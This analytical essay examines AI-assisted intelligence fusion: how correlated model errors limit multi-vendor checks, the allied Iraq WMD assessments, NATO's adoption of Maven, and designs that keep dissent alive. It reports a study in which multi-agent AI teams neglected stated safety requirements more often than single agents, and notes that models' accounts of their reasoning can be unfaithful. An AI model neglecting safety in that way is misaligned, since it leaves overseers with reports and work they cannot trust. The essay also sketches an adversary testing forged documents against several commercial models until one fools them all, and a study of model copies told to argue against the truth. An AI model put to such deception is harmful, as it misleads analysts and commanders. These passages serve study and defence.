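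Pairing models from different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple programs to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and with a second way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. A less accurate model from another company can also be a worse check than a more accurate one from the same company.

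Which models make the same mistakes varies from test to test. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error scores of eight models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. The two tests used different tasks and may have used different versions of the models. An agency that chose Claude and Gemini because of the first result could find that they made the same mistakes on its own work.

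Researchers also haven't settled why models share errors. Begin and colleagues blame training that rewards the answers people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues tried a related method on three different models, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results could be right, because such training may make one model's answers more consistent without making them more like the answers of other companies' models.

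### From test questions to secret evidence

None of these researchers gave models classified reports or documents that an enemy had forged. Intelligence work might in some ways produce less overlap in errors than the tests did, because many test questions depend on what a model remembers, and companies train their models on much of the same public text. An analyst's model would work mainly from the reports in front of it. But errors still correlated at 0.39 in Kohli's sentence test, which is closer to this work because the models had everything they needed on the page. That test resembles checking whether a summary follows from a report.

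A false source such as Curveball, however, can make models' errors more correlated by misleading every model that reads its reports. A test that uses only honest evidence can't detect these shared errors, so the correlation it measures is probably too low for questions on which someone is trying to deceive.

An enemy can also look for weaknesses that several models share. It could buy access to commercial models, try a thousand versions of a forged cable and send only one that fooled them all. If each of three models had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting a given forgery, about one version in a thousand would fool all three. If their errors were correlated, the forger would need far fewer attempts. A low average error rate would offer little protection, because the enemy would send only forgeries that had already passed its tests.

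The experiment closest to deception in these studies is by Begin and colleagues, who told some copies of a model to work against the truth. When the copies debated, one hostile copy among ten did little harm, and the group was right 74 percent of the time. With nine hostile copies, that fell to 44 percent. The hostile copies acted by arguing with the others, whereas a forged document gives every model the same false evidence before any argument begins.

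These results are also for language models. The image classifiers that label trucks and aircraft learn from different data and can fail for different reasons, such as bad light or an unusual camera angle, so an agency would have to measure separately how correlated their errors are.

Measuring shared mistakes on real intelligence is difficult because the truth may not emerge for years. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. An analyst could ask each model whether a covered truck is carrying a missile launcher and, separately, whether it is not. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error, and the analyst can detect it without knowing what is in the truck. In one comparison, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove it for at least 11 percent. The method cannot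 detect the error if both models consistently say the truck holds a launcher when it holds cement, which is the mistake a good decoy would cause.

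## Allies that rely on one vendor's picture

Allied countries can repeat one another's mistakes, much as AI models can. In 2002 the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were reading many of the same reports about Iraq's weapons. Some analysts in Canada, Australia and Britain still doubted claims that most American agencies accepted. They could do this because they judged the reports separately. NATO's operations command now uses a version of Maven, so allies may come to share both the reports and the software that sorts and labels them.

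### Canada's doubts about Iraq

At the end of August 2002, a small office that wrote assessments for Canada's senior officials led a joint Canadian paper on Iraq. Alan Barnes, who ran the office's Middle East division, describes the paper in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. The analysts concluded that any chemical agents or missiles left from before the 1991 Gulf War would be few and probably unusable, and they saw no convincing sign that Iraq was making new chemical weapons. They also rejected the American evidence of a nuclear program, because a real program would have needed far more equipment and raw material than the scattered items the Americans cited.

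Barnes writes that the allies had largely the same information but started from different assumptions. The Canadians did not share the American presumption that missing evidence meant good concealment. They thought Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, still wanted the weapons but might have suspended the work.

Suppose an analyst starts 80 percent sure a program exists and thinks each search has an even chance of missing it. After two independent searches find nothing, she should be only 50 percent sure. An analyst who also starts at 80 percent but believes Iraq can hide anything will stay there however many searches fail.

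The Canadians were not entirely independent, because they knew that many allied analysts shared their doubts and this made them more confident. That was reasonable where the doubters had their own expertise, as the US Energy Department's centrifuge specialists did, but it meant that Canada's view partly reflected the American dissents.

In a 2020 study quoted by paNOW, Barnes says the most notable difference was that nobody outside the Canadian assessment offices put significant pressure on them to slant their analysis. The government was not using intelligence to win support for a war. *Politics and intelligence analysis* (2023) drew on interviews with more than sixty people in and around Canadian intelligence and also found almost no cases of "hard politicization".

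Canada's dependence on the United States led to some pressure from within the bureaucracy. Some officials feared that contradicting the Americans would damage the intelligence relationship, and critics asked why they should believe a tiny office over the vast American agencies. After Canada declined to join the invasion in 2003, the United States did cut the intelligence on Iraq it sent to Canada, then reversed the decision several months later. Canada lost some reports from human sources, but the volume of intercepts hardly changed.

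Barnes is judging his own office's work. The Canadian government has released only parts of the assessments, so he reconstructed some of their conclusions from the memories of people involved. Canada's security service has released very little, which makes it hard to know whether all the Canadian agencies agreed.

### Two Australian agencies with the same reports

Australia is a better test of method, because two of its agencies read the same intelligence for the same government. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) reported to the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) served the defense department and the armed forces. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD examined both agencies in *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003) and found that about 97 percent of Australia's intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies.

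Until September 2002, both agencies described the evidence of renewed weapons work as patchy. ONA then became more certain. On January 31, 2003, its analysts wrote that Saddam's efforts to deceive inspectors left little doubt that "he must have WMD". DIO's analysts still wrote that they knew of no chemical weapons production, and in March they noted that nobody had confirmed that mobile germ factories existed.

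In the months before the war, both agencies were receiving about ten times as many reports as in the first eight months of 2002. The share from sources with a good record doubled, from 11 to 22 percent, but the number from other sources still rose nearly ninefold. The parliamentary committee thought that ONA had relied, perhaps uncritically, on this growing body of reports. The committee could not tell how many separate sources lay behind even the better ones.

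Philip Flood, a former head of ONA, reviewed the same events for the prime minister and judged his old agency less harshly in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies* (Flood, 2004). He dated the main split to late January 2003, called ONA's reasoning defensible though mistaken, and found no sign of political influence. The members of parliament had found a sudden change between September 12 and 13, 2002, and suspected that ONA had unconsciously followed a policy already "running strong". They had read only extracts, including 14 of at least 189 DIO reports, so Flood's dating may be more reliable. But both inquiries found that DIO's caution had been justified.

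DIO's expertise probably explains much of the difference. It had six to ten weapons analysts working on Iraq, all with relevant technical training or experience, and several had worked with UN inspectors. ONA had one or two, none with a specific technical background in these weapons. Legal independence does not explain the difference, since the law protected ONA's conclusions from political direction but not DIO's. DIO's distance from the decision may have helped a little, because ONA was closer to the prime minister and checked the references to intelligence in his speeches.

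Flood notes that the judge who designed Australia's system in the 1970s wanted one central assessment office, and that the overlap that let the two agencies check each other was incidental. Ministers received the two agencies' papers separately and had to find the disagreements themselves. Australia also had a formal joint product, the National Assessment, in which agencies could record dissents. They had done so once in 220 assessments, about two decades earlier. Nobody wrote a National Assessment on Iraq.

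Flood nevertheless recommended reducing duplication between ONA and DIO, and he thought permanent teams of official critics were too expensive for a small country. His concern about cost was reasonable, but less overlap would have made disagreement from a second agency less likely. He did want the agencies to state their remaining differences clearly, which would have made DIO's caution more useful to ministers.

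Disagreements could also get lost between allies. A former analyst at INR, the US State Department's intelligence bureau, said the bureau had told Australia's ONA early in 2002 that it doubted the story about African uranium. The Australian agencies said they learned of the dispute only when they received the full classified American estimate in January 2003.

### The report that British specialists did not see

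In Britain, Brian Jones headed the defense intelligence section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His staff thought the government's public dossier of September 2002 was worded with too much certainty. They did not object to including a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but they wanted the dossier to introduce it with "intelligence suggests", not "we judge".

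Jones's superiors believed that a new report from MI6, the foreign intelligence service, justified the firmer wording. MI6 did not want Jones's staff to see the report, and according to The Independent, the chief and deputy chief of defense intelligence accepted this. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of sources. The supposed source denied having supplied the information.

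The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official inquiry led by Lord Butler, criticized the secrecy that kept an intelligence report from the few people in British intelligence with the technical knowledge to judge its "reliability and significance". The inquiry found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to a summary published by the Acronym Institute.

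Jones's staff had not seen a report that their superiors had. This helped them because the report was bad, but it would have hurt them if it had been true. Butler drew the better lesson, that specialists should have been able to examine the report.

| Who doubted the claims | Evidence | Method | Distance from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment office | Largely the same as its allies' | Accepted that missing weapons might not exist | Its government was not arguing for war |
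| Australia's DIO | The same as ONA's | More technical expertise | Slightly farther from the prime minister than ONA |
| Jones's staff in Britain | Lacked one report, later withdrawn | Technical expertise | Did not control the dossier's wording |

The doubters did less well on biological weapons. The Canadians felt unable to rule out that Iraq had smallpox, and DIO judged in October 2002 that Iraq still had biological agents. British intelligence later withdrew claims that Iraq had recently produced such agents because the sources were unreliable. Like INR, the doubters were better at spotting weak inferences than unreliable sources.

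### What NATO and Britain have agreed with Palantir

NATO finished buying its version of Maven on March 25, 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by its communications agency, NCIA. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the command planned to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement, and that NATO did not disclose the price. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months after NATO set out what it needed, according to DefenseScoop.

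NATO describes the system as a "common data-enabled warfighting capability" with AI tools that include large language models. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, wrote that Palantir developed, delivered and implemented the software. Janes reported that NATO had installed it at its military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral Morley said NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do, and urged care over how it takes in and gives out data.

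His caution is sensible, because NATO's announcements leave open who approves changes to the models and whether a member can take back data it has contributed. Palantir says its customers own and control their data. That would protect NATO from some kinds of misuse, but if NATO stopped using Palantir's software, it would still need other software that could read the data.

In September 2025, Britain's defense ministry and Palantir announced a partnership to develop AI for military planning and targeting. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European headquarters for defense. The headquarters brings jobs and puts engineers near the ministry, but it does not show who would control the software if Britain had a dispute with Washington.

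Other European governments have been warier. In 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik published the findings of an army staff study that advised against using Palantir. The study warned that the American government might gain access to sensitive data, and that the army might depend on the company's specialists in a crisis. Palantir rejected the claim about data. Switzerland is neutral, but an ally could have the same concerns. France's defense ministry paid French companies to develop its own data platform, Artemis.IA, to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. But France's domestic intelligence service has used Palantir since 2016, which suggests that a replacement is hard to find quickly.

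### Data, software and judgment

An ally can depend on a supplier for data, software or judgment. Ukraine's dependence on American data became a problem in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued at the White House. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government program. It resumed sharing on March 11, after Ukraine accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

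Ukraine had its own battlefield software, called Delta, and its own analysts, but neither could replace American satellites. Ukraine did not lose all allied intelligence, since France said it would continue to share its own. The pause's effect on the fighting is hard to judge. That month, Russian troops retook much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but they had been advancing before the pause began. NATO finalized its purchase of Maven two weeks after the sharing resumed.

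A country that depends on a vendor's software may still have its own radar and satellite data but lose the program that combines them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how this could begin. Palantir says its software works with models from different companies, but CSIS notes that few models are available on classified networks. If a similar dispute involved a model that NATO's version of the software relied on, European officers could lose tools even though their governments had no part in the dispute.

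An ally depends on another's judgment when it accepts a conclusion without examining the evidence for it. A country can import nearly all its data and still reach its own conclusions, as DIO shows. But relying on an ally for data can lead to relying on its judgment. Canadian officials wanted their analysts to agree with the Americans partly to keep the intelligence coming.

Allies could also come to depend on a shared platform's judgments without anyone pressuring them. If all 32 NATO members started from the same Maven labels and their errors correlated at 0.8, they would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent judges under the earlier formula.

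There is no public evidence that any ally has given up its national assessments because of Maven. NATO bought the system for its own command, and its members still have their own intelligence services. The greater risk may be that a small service gradually stops assigning analysts to subjects the shared system seems to cover.

### Why allies want a common platform

Most NATO members could not build a system like Maven themselves. Even assigning enough analysts can be difficult. ONA had about 36 analysts in 2003, and only three of them worked in the sections that covered Iraq before the war, none of them full time. When the flow of reports increased tenfold, they had little chance of tracing each claim to its source. Software that traced the claims could have made ONA more independent by showing how much of the evidence came from untested informants.

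Separate pictures can also get people killed. Allies who fly over the same territory need to know where one another's aircraft are, as Kuwait showed in 2026 when it shot down three American jets. An independent national system is dangerous to use in a joint operation if it cannot exchange tracks with its neighbors.

An ally can share a system and still keep separate analysis. Before the invasion of Iraq, Australia placed intelligence staff inside American headquarters so that its forces could use the American picture. It also sent its own analysts and set up secure links to its agencies at home. Flood credits this integration with much of the operation's intelligence success, and writes that Australian commanders still received independent analysis. The arrangement depended on relationships that the two countries had built over many years, so Australia could not have set it up at the last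 minute.

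## Designs that keep rival hypotheses and dissent in AI fusion

Australian commanders could use the American picture of Iraq and still hear a different opinion, because their own analysts had come with them. Many headquarters and most air defense crews have no second team to ask. Engineers, psychologists and intelligence officers have proposed ways to preserve disagreement in or around a fusion system, but few have been tested under realistic conditions.

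### Keeping two identities open for one aircraft

In 1979 the engineer Donald Reid described multiple hypothesis tracking, a way for a tracking program to put off deciding on a doubtful match until it has more data.

Suppose a friendly jet and an enemy jet fly so close together that the radar shows only one blip. When two blips reappear, the computer predicts from the jets' earlier courses that the friendly one should be at mile 0 on a north–south line and the enemy at mile 2. The blips are at miles 0.5 and 1. If the typical error is 1 mile and the errors follow a bell curve, each way of matching the jets to the blips gets a weight of e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared distances, in miles, between each jet's predicted position and its matched blip.

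| Assignment | Misses (miles) | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet at 0.5, enemy at 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 73% |
| Friendly jet at 1, enemy at 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 27% |

Reid's method keeps both assignments, whereas a program that had to choose at once would put the enemy label on the blip at mile 1. Suppose that blip then sends a friendly IFF reply. If a friendly jet's reply gets through 90 percent of the time and a stray reply appears on an enemy 1 percent of the time, the probability of the less likely assignment rises from 27 to 97 percent, and Reid's method swaps the labels.

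Every unresolved pair doubles the number of combinations, so twenty pairs produce more than a million. The program therefore has to prune (delete) the least likely ones. If it had deleted every combination below 30 percent, it would have lost the true assignment before the IFF reply arrived. It would then have had to treat the reply as a stray, and the friendly jet would have kept the enemy label.

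A lower limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a busy system deletes a thousand assignments a day that each have a 1 percent chance of being true, it will delete about ten true ones. Designers could reduce the harm by keeping any assignment, even an improbable one, in which the target is friendly or civilian.

Reid's method also allows that a signal may have come from another object. On the USS Vincennes, a program using this method might have retained the possibility that the military IFF reply came from a fighter on the ground. But it would have helped Captain Rogers only if his display had shown both possibilities.

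### Testing rival explanations against the evidence

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a paper method with a similar aim, called analysis of competing hypotheses. It is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for the first explanation they think of. The analyst lists possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She adds up only the negative ratings and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

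Heuer had good reason to stress contrary evidence, because supporting evidence can fit several explanations, as Iraq's statement about its aluminum tubes did. But ignoring support can give odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example that could apply to the covered truck. Suppose four of five reports strongly suggest a missile launcher and one strongly conflicts with it. One of the same reports mildly conflicts with a cement truck, and the rest have little bearing on it. Because the method counts only conflicts, it ranks the cement truck first, with a score of −1 against −2 for the launcher.

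Mandel and his co-authors tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The researchers compared the analysts' answers with probabilities calculated from the same information.

| Result | Used the method | Did not |
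|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The difference in error could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The last two rows come from *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which examined the analysts' written work. It also found that only five of the trained analysts relied solely on contrary evidence, as the method requires. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports no improvement in probability judgments when the evidence was uncertain.

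Ignoring the tribes' sizes is a serious fault. In the truck example, suppose the evidence is four times as likely with a launcher as with a cement truck. The probability of a launcher is then 80 percent if the two were equally likely beforehand, but only 17 percent if one such truck in 20 carries a launcher.

Analysts who used the method were, however, much better at judging which of the 12 facts were useful, though this did not make their answers more accurate. The instructions also named all four possible answers, which made the test easier for the untrained group. In 2002, by contrast, many analysts never seriously considered that Iraq had no weapons, and a method that forces people to write down such a possibility could help even if its scoring rule is poor. The analysts in the test averaged only 14 months' experience, and they knew that the prisoner was telling the truth.

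AI can do much of the work of finding explanations and evidence. IARPA's *REASON*, a research program of the US intelligence agencies, aims to point analysts to evidence they have overlooked and show which alternative explanations have the most support. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 language models propose explanations. They gave the models 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, company filings and reports of computer failures, with the conclusions removed. Another model then compared the proposed explanations in pairs, and its ranking of the 15 models closely matched that of human experts.

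In some runs, the models could use 12 techniques from intelligence training, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. The effect depended on the model. Kimi K2.5, the weakest, rose from winning 12 percent of its comparisons to 21 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72 to 57 percent. In several cases Zhong and colleagues examined, a model worked out multiple good explanations but left most of them out of its final answer.

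That failure is also a form of pruning, but it happens in prose, where nobody sets the pruning limit. A fusion system could guard against it by saving every explanation the model seriously considered and the reason for each rejection. The comparisons scored explanations on how well grounded, varied and useful they were, so they do not show how often a model's list included the true one.

### Panels of different models

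Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University wrote in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that AI tools should not all push analysts toward the same answer. She recommends combining several models with human judgment. She also wants agencies to mark which parts of an assessment AI wrote and with what prompts, require dissent and alternative analysis, train analysts in AI's weaknesses, and investigate AI-assisted judgments that turn out wrong.

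Pfaff does not say how different the models have to be. The obvious test is how strongly their errors correlate, and by that measure three leading models of 2026 were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. An agency should measure the correlation on its own kind of question, which takes a lot of data. Suppose two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time. On 200 test questions, both would be wrong about 11 times if their errors correlated at 0.5 and about 6 times if they correlated at 0.2. Luck could easily shift either count by three, so 200 questions would barely be enough to tell a poor pair from a good one. On 2,000 questions, the counts would be about 110 and 56. An agency can collect 2,000 photographs of trucks whose contents it later learned, but it will never have 2,000 settled questions about whether a government means to build a bomb.

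Giving one model several roles is cheaper but adds less independent analysis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. AI analysts work in separate sessions with different techniques, and each must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. Intelligence agencies could adopt that rule now. But the system also counts agreement between the AI analysts as corroboration, which is risky if they share a model. *Analytica* (2026) compared several ways of organizing a model's reasoning and found that they often reached similar conclusions. The paper suggests that these methods shared evidence and perhaps biases from the underlying model.

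### One agent in charge of the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that letting AI agents talk and check one another did not reliably make them safer, which matters if several agents work on the fused picture. In one task, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. They had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

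A single agent usually favored safety more than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught about 59% of sepsis cases fewer, in percentage points, than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

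Of the many remedies Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the most reliable was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. A safety lead without that document helped more with some models than with others. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

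Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that teams did worse than single agents because their members less often tested the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it would miss sick patients, and less often fixed the problem when they did notice. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but much less of it in the news task. Commander Carlson made a similar mistake in 1988 when he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes had a better picture than he did.

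The results come only from Claude models, and they measure caution more than accuracy. A program that treated every patient would catch every case, and an officer in charge of preventing mistaken strikes could likewise hold up every report, including true ones. The experiment still gives a good reason to make one person or agent responsible for asking whether the whole picture is right, and to let them stop a report.

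### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A headquarters can also appoint someone to object. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if the objector is sincere. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants talked with group members whose arguments the experimenters had scripted about how much compensation an injured person should get. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the member's arguments were word for word the same.

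People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed. People who faced real dissent thought more widely, and in a later experiment real dissent also led to better solutions. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter frees others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

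Groups tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that including a member who really preferred another choice reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

An AI critic is by definition appointed, but it avoids some of the problems people have in that role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people find it hard to argue for views they don't hold, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it. It cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's predictions under the right conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections made them feel less alone: "It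 wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the group would make the same decision anyway.

An AI critic may be most useful when it supports a junior person who already has doubts. The Israeli lookouts who reported men with maps at the Gaza fence had arguments but no superior who would listen. An AI that laid out their reports beside the captured attack plan might have made those reports harder to dismiss.

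### Recording judgments before the answer appears

A headquarters can find out which analysts disagree with the fused answer by asking for their judgments before they see it. An analyst who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's, will object to 80 percent of its mistakes if she answers first. If she sees the system's answer first and goes along with it half the times she would have disagreed, she will object to only 40 percent.

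This procedure also produces many false alarms. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, she would contradict it on 230 of 1,000 yes-or-no reports and be right on only 40 of those 230. A headquarters would therefore have to reserve the procedure for decisions that are hard to undo.

There seems to be no good experiment on intelligence analysts who record their views before seeing an AI's. The nearest evidence is from the tribes test. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged all 50 analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Part of the gain from averaging was purely mathematical, because averaging random numbers also reduced the error a lot. But averaging the analysts also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three analysts,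 so it is worth collecting two or three separate opinions, but a fourth or fifth adds little.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team, recommends saving every judgment exactly as the analyst made it, so that the team can score it once the outcome is known and no one can soften it in hindsight. The writers admit that they don't yet have a long track record. Analysts should still be free to change their minds after seeing the fused picture, since it may include evidence they lacked. The system only has to keep both answers and the reason for the change.

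None of this works if the analyst has already read an AI summary of the reports. She needs the original photograph, transcript or message, just as Louis Sarris had the military's own monthly figures in 1963.

### Tracing reports to their sources

The same practitioners want each item to carry a record of its source, the software that flagged it and the analysts who handled it. Such records would expose most double counting. In the earlier truck example, the system could have recognized the three units' reports as copies and kept its confidence in a launcher at 80 percent instead of raising it to 99.6. Where records are missing, covariance intersection can protect position estimates from double counting, but only if someone notices the gap.

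Source records cannot show what nobody wrote down. If the informant heard about the missile from the man on the phone but didn't say so, the record will show two sources instead of one. Agencies also hide their sources from one another, often for good reason. They could give each source a code number that is the same in every report, so that readers could count sources without learning who they are. But an enemy who stole the reports could then tell which ones came from the same person.

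The record should also come from the software's log of the files it opened. The Cipher Brief warns that a model's account of its reasoning does not reliably show how it reached a conclusion.

A separate team with access to the raw data can also look for things the fused picture left out. The officers who recognized NORAD's false alarms had such access. In an AI system, the team would need its own feed of reports that the software hasn't yet ranked or summarized. Besides checking the most dangerous decisions, the team should read a random sample of the other reports, because otherwise the fused picture would determine where it looked.

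### Alternative analysis on every question

For most of the history of intelligence, agencies saved second analyses for a few major questions because they took scarce experts away from other work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has changed this. Analysts are supposed to test their conclusions against rival explanations and contrary reports, and software can now do so at scale. Judgments about a ship's cargo or a covered truck could get the kind of challenge once reserved for subjects like Soviet missiles.

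This is a strong argument. Most reports have never had a second reader, so even a mediocre AI critic would be an improvement. The critic can be useful even if its objections are usually wrong and it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model. If it finds one overlooked report that names the cargo, the analyst can check that report herself.

Reading the objections still takes a lot of staff time. At the 342 targets a day that the Pentagon reported in the Iran war, spending five minutes on each AI objection would take more than 28 hours a day, or about four people on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters could manage that, and it is far fewer than the 22 people needed to give every target a separate half-hour reading. The greater danger is that everyone stops reading the objections. The article warns that analytic methods can become "performative", and Directive 203 already lets an analyst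 satisfy a reviewer with a weak alternative. A headquarters could check for this by counting how often an objection changes a decision. If none does in a month, either the AI's objections are useless or staff are ignoring them.

### One disputed report

Suppose the fused picture shows a missile launcher at the rail yard and a planner proposes a strike, but an imagery analyst thinks the object is a cement truck. The design below combines the most promising ideas and takes 45 minutes.

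| Minutes | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | A named review officer marks the report "disputed" on every map and holds the strike | Review officer, for all 45 minutes |
| 5–25 | Two analysts who have not seen the label judge the original photograph, call and informant's report separately | 40 minutes |
| 5–25 | A source specialist uses the software's log to find copied reports and shared sources | 20 minutes |
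| 5–25 | Two AI models from different companies look for evidence against each explanation | None |
| 25–35 | The analysts read each other's reasons and the AI objections, and record any change of mind | 20 minutes |
| 35–45 | The review officer writes one page for the commander | Counted above |

The review takes about two hours of staff time, though the times given here are assumed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave each AI analyst up to 60 minutes for a full statistical study, so 20 minutes to examine three short reports seems reasonable. The analyst who raised the dispute does not take part in the separate judgments, but the commander can call her.

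The commander would see something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Disputed: missile launcher or cement truck |
| Fusion system | 80% launcher; showed 99.6% before the review removed three copied reports |
| Analysts' first judgments | 35% and 60% launcher |
| After reading each other's reasons | 30% and 45% launcher |
| Separate sources | Two: a photograph and a phone call. The informant was repeating the caller |
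| Best evidence for a launcher | The truck's length matches a known type |
| Best evidence against | Cement trucks used this yard on three of the past five days |
| What would settle it | A drone can photograph the rear of the truck in 30 minutes |
| Risk of waiting | The truck may leave, but the drone can follow it |

The page keeps the numbers separate. Averaging the system's 80 percent with the analysts' final judgments would give about 52 percent, which would hide that both analysts moved away from the system's estimate after comparing reasons. It would also treat three readings of one photograph as independent. The drone entry is probably the most useful, because it gives the commander an option besides striking or doing nothing.

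A ship's captain with only five minutes could not wait for this page, but the display could still show both possible identities and the name of anyone who disagreed, so that the captain could call that person.

Keeping the four staff members on duty around the clock would take about 20 people, allowing for shifts and leave. Working without a break, they could review 32 reports a day, or about one in eleven of the targets American forces were hitting in Iran. The review officer would therefore have to choose which reports to review, and should probably start with those on buildings, because buildings will not move during the 45-minute review.
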